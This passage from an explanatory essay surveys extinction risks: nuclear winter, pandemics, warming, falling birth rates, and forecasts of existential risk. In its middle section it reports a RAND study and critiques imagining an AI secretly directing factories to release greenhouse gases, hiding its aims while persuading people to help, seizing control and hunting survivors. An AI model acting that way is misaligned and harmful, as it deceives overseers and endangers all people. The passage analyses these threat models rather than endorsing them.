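*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) tested how the amount of fuel burned affects the climate. When 10 kilograms per square metre burned, the soot soon left the atmosphere and had no effect on the average global climate. When 160 kilograms per square metre burned in 100 simultaneous firestorms, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. Researchers need to know how much of a modern city would burn to choose between these results, but no modern city has suffered a nuclear attack.

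The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, did not settle the dispute. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its task excluded radioactive fallout. It found uncertainties at every step from the explosion to the harvest, and warned that they accumulate. For future studies, it suggested smaller wars than the worst case of Xia and colleagues, the largest with 2,000 warheads. That worst case uses 4,400, more than all countries together now have deployed with missiles and aircraft.

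In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) writes that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories tend to find severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a country that would starve after a successful first strike has little reason to launch one. He adds that the scientists who first warned of nuclear winter were not politically neutral either. These interests are a reason to want independent studies, but they don't show how much of Lahore would burn. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027.

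Even the most pessimistic of these estimates falls well short of extinction. Xia and colleagues used 2010 populations, which totalled 6.7 billion in the countries they studied. If 5.3 billion starved and the explosions killed another 360 million, about a billion people would be left. Australia and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, and the climate would largely recover within about a decade.

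It is harder to say whether the survivors could rebuild a technological society. Books and a great deal of scrap metal would help them, but they would have less coal and ore near the surface than people had when industry first spread. They might also still have nuclear weapons and reasons to use them. The studies of soot and crops stop well before any rebuilding, so they are not evidence about whether a collapse would be permanent.

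### Natural and engineered pandemics

Some pandemics have killed a large share of the people they reached. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of people worldwide, according to *Extinction of the human species*. The same paper cites an estimate that diseases carried by Europeans killed 90 per cent of the indigenous people of the Americas in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Those deaths came from several diseases over many decades, among people whose ancestors had never been exposed to them and who also faced conquest and forced labour. Even so, the survivors have tens of millions of descendants today.

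Disease is known to have contributed to only 3.7 per cent of recorded species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. One reason is that an epidemic needs new hosts to infect. Suppose each sick person infects three others at first. Once two-thirds of the people they would have infected are dead or immune, each infects only one, and the epidemic stops growing. It usually dies out before reaching everyone. People also differ in resistance, and some live on remote islands or in other places that a carrier may never visit.

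Even a disease that reached everyone would have to be extraordinarily deadly to cause human extinction. If it killed 99.99 per cent of people, more than 800,000 would survive. *Extinction of the human species* therefore concludes that a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause, though one might wipe out a population already reduced by another disaster.

Someone might engineer a disease to overcome these limits. Natural selection does not favour a disease that wipes out its hosts, but a person could want to create one. Humanity's long survival is therefore good evidence against natural plagues that deadly, but not against engineered ones.

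Several states have had large biological weapons programmes, though a treaty now bans such weapons. In the 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with near-apocalyptic beliefs, tried to make a weapon from anthrax and carried out deadly attacks with nerve gas. Such groups are rare, and this one's biological attacks failed. But as the necessary skills and equipment become easier to obtain, a group may need less talent to succeed. This worry underlies Sotos's model, in which many people have the means to carry out such an attack and a tiny fraction use them.

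Researchers sometimes also worry about accidents. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria" because these synthetic organisms, which do not yet exist, might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants worldwide.

There is no record from which to calculate the risk of extinction from an engineered disease. *Extinction of the human species* cites one assessment that calls the risk "extremely low" but does not rule extinction out, while Ord's estimate is far higher. A disease could end a technological society much more easily than it could end the species. If enough people died or stayed at home in fear, nobody would run the power stations, deliver food or keep order. The survivors would still have buildings, machines and farmland in good condition, so they would be better placed than survivors of a nuclear war.

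### Extreme warming and damaged ecosystems

Global warming is already happening, but how far it will go and how much harm it will do are uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in its latest full assessment that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the Earth by 2.5 to 4°C. This range is narrower than earlier ones, so the most extreme warming now looks less likely. But thawing permafrost could release methane, and some parts of the climate system might pass tipping points after which they would keep changing by themselves.

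*Extinction of the human species* describes one extreme possibility for global warming. In a model with 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, about three times the present level, the low clouds that shade much of the ocean broke up. This warmed the Earth by 8°C on top of the warming from the carbon dioxide itself. If each doubling of carbon dioxide adds 3°C, the gas would have caused about 6.6°C of warming since pre-industrial times, making nearly 15°C in all. The modellers stressed that large uncertainties remain.

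Warming like that would probably make much of the tropics too hot for outdoor work, and it would ruin farming over huge areas. But it would develop over decades or centuries, and the coldest places would become warm enough to live in. Most researchers therefore see extreme warming as a possible cause of famine, mass migration, war and collapse rather than a direct cause of extinction. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill conclude that the direct risk of extinction is very low. Kemp and colleagues object that scientists have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored", and that warming can make other dangers worse. Their objection is a good reason to study those cases, but it isn't in itself evidence that they are likely.

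Species loss and other damage to ecosystems could do great harm, because people depend on other living things for food, clean water and much else. However, Kareiva and Carranza argued in a 2018 review that civilisation would survive unless something as unlikely as the loss of 90 per cent of biodiversity occurred.

Disasters may also combine. If a nuclear war left a billion people alive, and a disease then killed 99 per cent of them, 10 million would remain. A famine that killed 99 per cent of those would leave 100,000, which is still more than the few thousand that might be enough for the species to recover. However, each disaster would affect the death toll of the next. Hungry people without hospitals would be more likely to die of a disease, but the disease would be less likely to spread between continents if planes had stopped flying.

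### Fewer births

A population can also disappear without any disaster. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) argues that humanity may die out because people choose to have too few children, and that the same could happen to any intelligent species that becomes rich and invents contraception.

A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The world average fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. Dougan fits a curve to these figures and extends it, which gives 1.5 in 2100 and about 1.35 from the 2200s onwards. At 1.35, each generation is about 64 per cent as large as the one before (1.35 / 2.1), so after ten generations, or roughly 300 years, a population would be about 1 per cent of its earlier size.

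In Dougan's projection, the world's population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084 and falls to 1 billion by 2300. Around the year 3000, it reaches 10,000, which Dougan treats as the threshold of extinction. If the birth rate instead fell to 0.6, which Dougan gives as South Korea's current rate, the population would reach that threshold in 2434.

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on birth rates staying low for centuries. Dougan supports this mainly by saying that no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling birth rate and that China's payments to parents have not worked. That evidence covers only a few decades, and anyone who extended the current trend in 1963 would have predicted endless population growth.

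Differences between families could also make the projection wrong. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population of 10 billion averages three children per woman and passes on its preference for larger families, while everyone else averages 1.35. After ten generations, the small group has grown from 100 million people to about 3.5 billion, and the others have shrunk from 9.9 billion to about 120 million. Many children would abandon their parents' preference, but the population would still recover if enough of them kept it. Low birth rates could end humanity only if they stayed below replacement in every lasting group, however small.

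Dougan considers whether a shrinking society would become poorer and people would start having more children again. He sees no evidence for this, and expects machines to keep life comfortable enough for birth rates to stay low. His forecast therefore depends on machines continuing to work while the society that builds and repairs them shrinks from billions of people to thousands. If the machines failed, contraceptives and well-paid careers might also become scarce, which would remove some of his reasons for expecting few births. Population decline thus seems more likely to end a complex technological society than to end the species.

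### Whether an AI could kill everyone deliberately

All these hazards leave survivors mainly because nothing goes looking for them. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether an AI could do what an unguided war or plague probably could not. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

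A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to. They studied three routes:

- **Nuclear war:** they concluded that an AI probably could not kill everyone even if it launched every warhead. People are too numerous and too spread out, the fires would produce less soot than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.
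- **Disease:** they considered extinction plausible. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find another way to reach them.
- **Climate change:** they concluded that extra carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But an AI could make the Earth uninhabitable if it secretly had factories produce several hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases.

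Vermeer writes that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the weapons or factories involved, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating after society collapsed in order to kill the survivors. This last condition resembles what Cotra calls self-sufficiency. Vermeer accepts that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

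The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. A commenter replies that critics ought to name a better method. The request is fair, but failing to name one proves little, since nobody in 1900 could have named a nuclear weapon.

The group's stronger objection is that an AI would not have to kill nearly everyone to take control. In 1940 a German air raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction by any method and as slowly as it liked. The commenter thinks this changes the subject, because RAND had asked about ways of killing everyone. But the objection does mean that the AI would not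 need the war or the plague, and it weakens RAND's point about isolated communities, since people who do not know they are in danger have no reason to hide.

RAND's first condition, that the AI must have extinction as an objective, is also open to doubt. An AI that boiled away the oceans to cool its computers would need to act deliberately and for a long time, but it could be indifferent to people rather than trying to kill them.

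## What forecasters and experts estimate

Research on soot or viruses can suggest how many people a disaster would kill, but the chance that it happens depends largely on what people decide to do. Many researchers therefore ask well-informed people to estimate that chance as a percentage.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, and published the results in July 2023. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics, mostly no more than two years ahead. In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant that more than 10 per cent of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people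 were left.

Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds, with prizes for good arguments. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. Those who came closest got a higher score, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute.

The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and of extinction at 6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war. The organisers asked about the deadliest diseases only in separate surveys, because they feared open discussion might spread dangerous ideas. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us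 about biorisk?*, reports that only seven experts on biological risk answered the final survey.

Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants may have looked mainly for evidence that supported their existing views, since no result would embarrass them for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

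### Ord's estimate and newer ones

In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at one in six. This is Ord's own judgement, meant to give the right order of magnitude rather than a precise figure. It covers extinction and anything else that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as a permanent collapse. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at one in ten, from engineered diseases at about one in 30, and from nuclear war at one in 1,000.

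In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because some gave very large figures. The question set no deadline, so the answers are not directly comparable with forecasts for 2100.

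*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 language models' answers to the same question. Nine-tenths fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among people. That agreement is weak evidence, because the models were trained on much the same human writing, including earlier estimates.

In March 2026, users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about three percentage points of this risk to AI.

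The table gives medians, except for Ord's own estimate and the Metaculus figure, which is a mean.

| Date | Who | Question | Catastrophe | Extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ord | Any cause, next 100 years | – | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | Any cause, by 2100 | 20% | 6% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Any cause, by 2100 | 9% | 1% |
| 2022 | AI experts | AI, by 2100 | 12% | 3% |
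| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| 2022 | Nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons, by 2100 | 8% | 0.55% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons, by 2100 | 4% | 0.074% |
| 2022 | Biological risk experts | Engineered disease, by 2100 | 3% | 1% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Engineered disease, by 2100 | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 2022 | Biological risk experts | Natural disease, by 2100 | 0.85% | 0.01% |
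| 2022 | Superforecasters | Natural disease, by 2100 | 1% | 0.0018% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | AI, no deadline | – | 5% |
| March 2026 | Metaculus users | Any cause, by 2100 | – | 5% |
| November 2026 | Language models | AI, no deadline | – | 10% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe, but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates implies that roughly 2 per cent of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 18 per cent of AI catastrophes. For the experts, the shares are 7 and 25 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that the difference may arise because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

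Individual researchers' estimates vary far more than these medians. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, puts the risk from AI below 0.01 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, estimates more than 10 per cent within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly estimates 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

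*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years. These are not forecasts of extinction, because the 24 kinds include fraud and loss of privacy.

### What a figure for one century implies

None of these estimates means that humanity will inevitably destroy itself. Even Marcus Williams' figure leaves a 30 per cent chance of survival, and it applies only if governments and companies do nothing to slow down. The median tournament expert thought humanity had a 94 per cent chance of reaching 2100.

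If every century carried Ord's one-in-six risk, humanity would have a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries, and its chance of survival would fall below 1 per cent after about 2,500 years. At the superforecasters' rate of 1 per cent every 78 years, that fall would take about 36,000 years. Both calculations assume that the risk stays constant, but Ord regards the present "time of perils" as temporary.

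The tournament's participants also assumed that the risk would change over time. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 0.01 per cent by 2030, 0.3 per cent by 2050 and 1 per cent by 2100. These figures imply a yearly risk that rises more than tenfold after 2030 and then stays roughly level.

In a survey after the tournament, participants also estimated the chance of extinction, assuming that machines able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The median superforecaster gave 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200. The median AI expert gave 6 per cent and 7 per cent. The experts apparently expected most of the danger to come before 2100, although only 23 of them answered.

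### How the early predictions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

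This does not show that the experts were right about extinction. They were less accurate than the superforecasters on clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Those who did well were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

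The superforecasters made their estimate in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so faster progress in AI since then is still a reason to raise it. But even when they assumed that very capable machines would arrive by 2070, their median estimate was only a sixth of the experts'. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what such machines would do and whether people could control them.

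### Forecasting something that has never happened

Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* explains that most of them took this rate to be zero for nuclear catastrophe, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10 per cent of humanity. Some then used the "rule of three", by which if something has not happened in *n* years, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its yearly chance is below 3/*n*. After 77 years, the limit is 3.9 per cent a year. A risk that high would make a catastrophe almost certain by 2100, but the record is also consistent with a risk close to zero.

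A longer historical record helps forecasters less than we might expect. Several teams calculated from past epidemics that a natural disease had a 20 to 24 per cent chance of killing more than 1 per cent of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median forecasts were much lower, at 3.6 per cent for superforecasters and 8.1 per cent for experts on biological risk. Most participants apparently thought that modern medicine had lowered the rate, but they had to judge for themselves by how much.

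Humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly show which estimates of extinction risk were more accurate. People who put the risk at 1 per cent gave survival a 99 per cent chance, and people who put it at 6 per cent still gave survival a 94 per cent chance. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compare the estimates.

Scoring people on how well they predict each other's forecasts avoids waiting for the outcomes, but it measures knowledge of opinions. The participants who were best at it gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth, which was only five people, gave a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction from AI, compared with 3 per cent for all the AI experts. Superforecasters scored well mainly because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have talked to for years.

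### Wording and the choice of people

Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Alongside the tournament, the Institute surveyed members of the public. Their median estimate was 5 per cent when they answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The two versions also gave different examples of familiar risks, which may have caused part of the difference. An Institute employee thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but the survey did not test them.

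Tournament participants could also read a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI. Four were exactly 5 per cent, which may have drawn answers towards that figure.

Definitions also differ between studies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* keeps the threshold of 10 per cent of humanity. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, which reports forecasts by 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, defines a nuclear catastrophe as one that kills at least 10 million people, or about one person in 800. Their probabilities therefore cannot be compared directly.

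Estimates also depend on who is asked. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. This bias was even clearer in the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, whose mean estimate before the event was 50.5 per cent, three times that of the AI researchers.

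Survey participants chosen for having no special interest in the subject may know little about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. The people who know the arguments best are often those who found them convincing, so a survey can't easily separate the effect of knowledge from that of prior belief.

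A median also doesn't show how widely estimates vary. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the middle 90 per cent of tournament forecasts for extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent. The estimates are therefore better evidence that informed people take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

### What people disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined the reasons behind such opinions, using language models to analyse 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and 2026. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about the effects of AI. Of the 209 that concerned existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models also broke each argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and searched for points where opposing arguments contradicted each other.

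In the debate about existential risk, about 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were over what causes what, 26 per cent over what will happen, 19 per cent over present or past facts, and 11 per cent over values. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good systems could stop any that go rogue. Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster allows no second chance.

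The podcast's guests are not a representative sample, and the language models may have misread some of what they left unsaid. But two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. The findings are also consistent with a 2023 follow-up to the tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The two groups' views hardly moved closer together, and they too disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

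Some guests argued that AI would protect humanity. Five of them gave the most common version, which is that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change threaten humanity and a superintelligence could deal with them, so AI is more likely to prevent self-destruction than to cause it. This shows at most that AI could protect people, and the argument still needs a reason why it would.

Six guests argued that AI would instead take over from humanity, because people would no longer be needed once machines could do whatever people do and copy themselves without help. The two predictions are compatible, because an AI could prevent a nuclear war and later replace humanity.

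Optimists and pessimists sometimes started from the same facts. Machines can hibernate, repair themselves and survive in space far better than people can. Four guests found this hopeful, because machines could carry life from Earth and humanity's legacy to other planets even if every human died. Two others concluded that humans would eventually disappear and the future would belong to machines. The two groups disagreed about whether a legacy without any people counts as humanity's survival, and more evidence about machines would not settle that.
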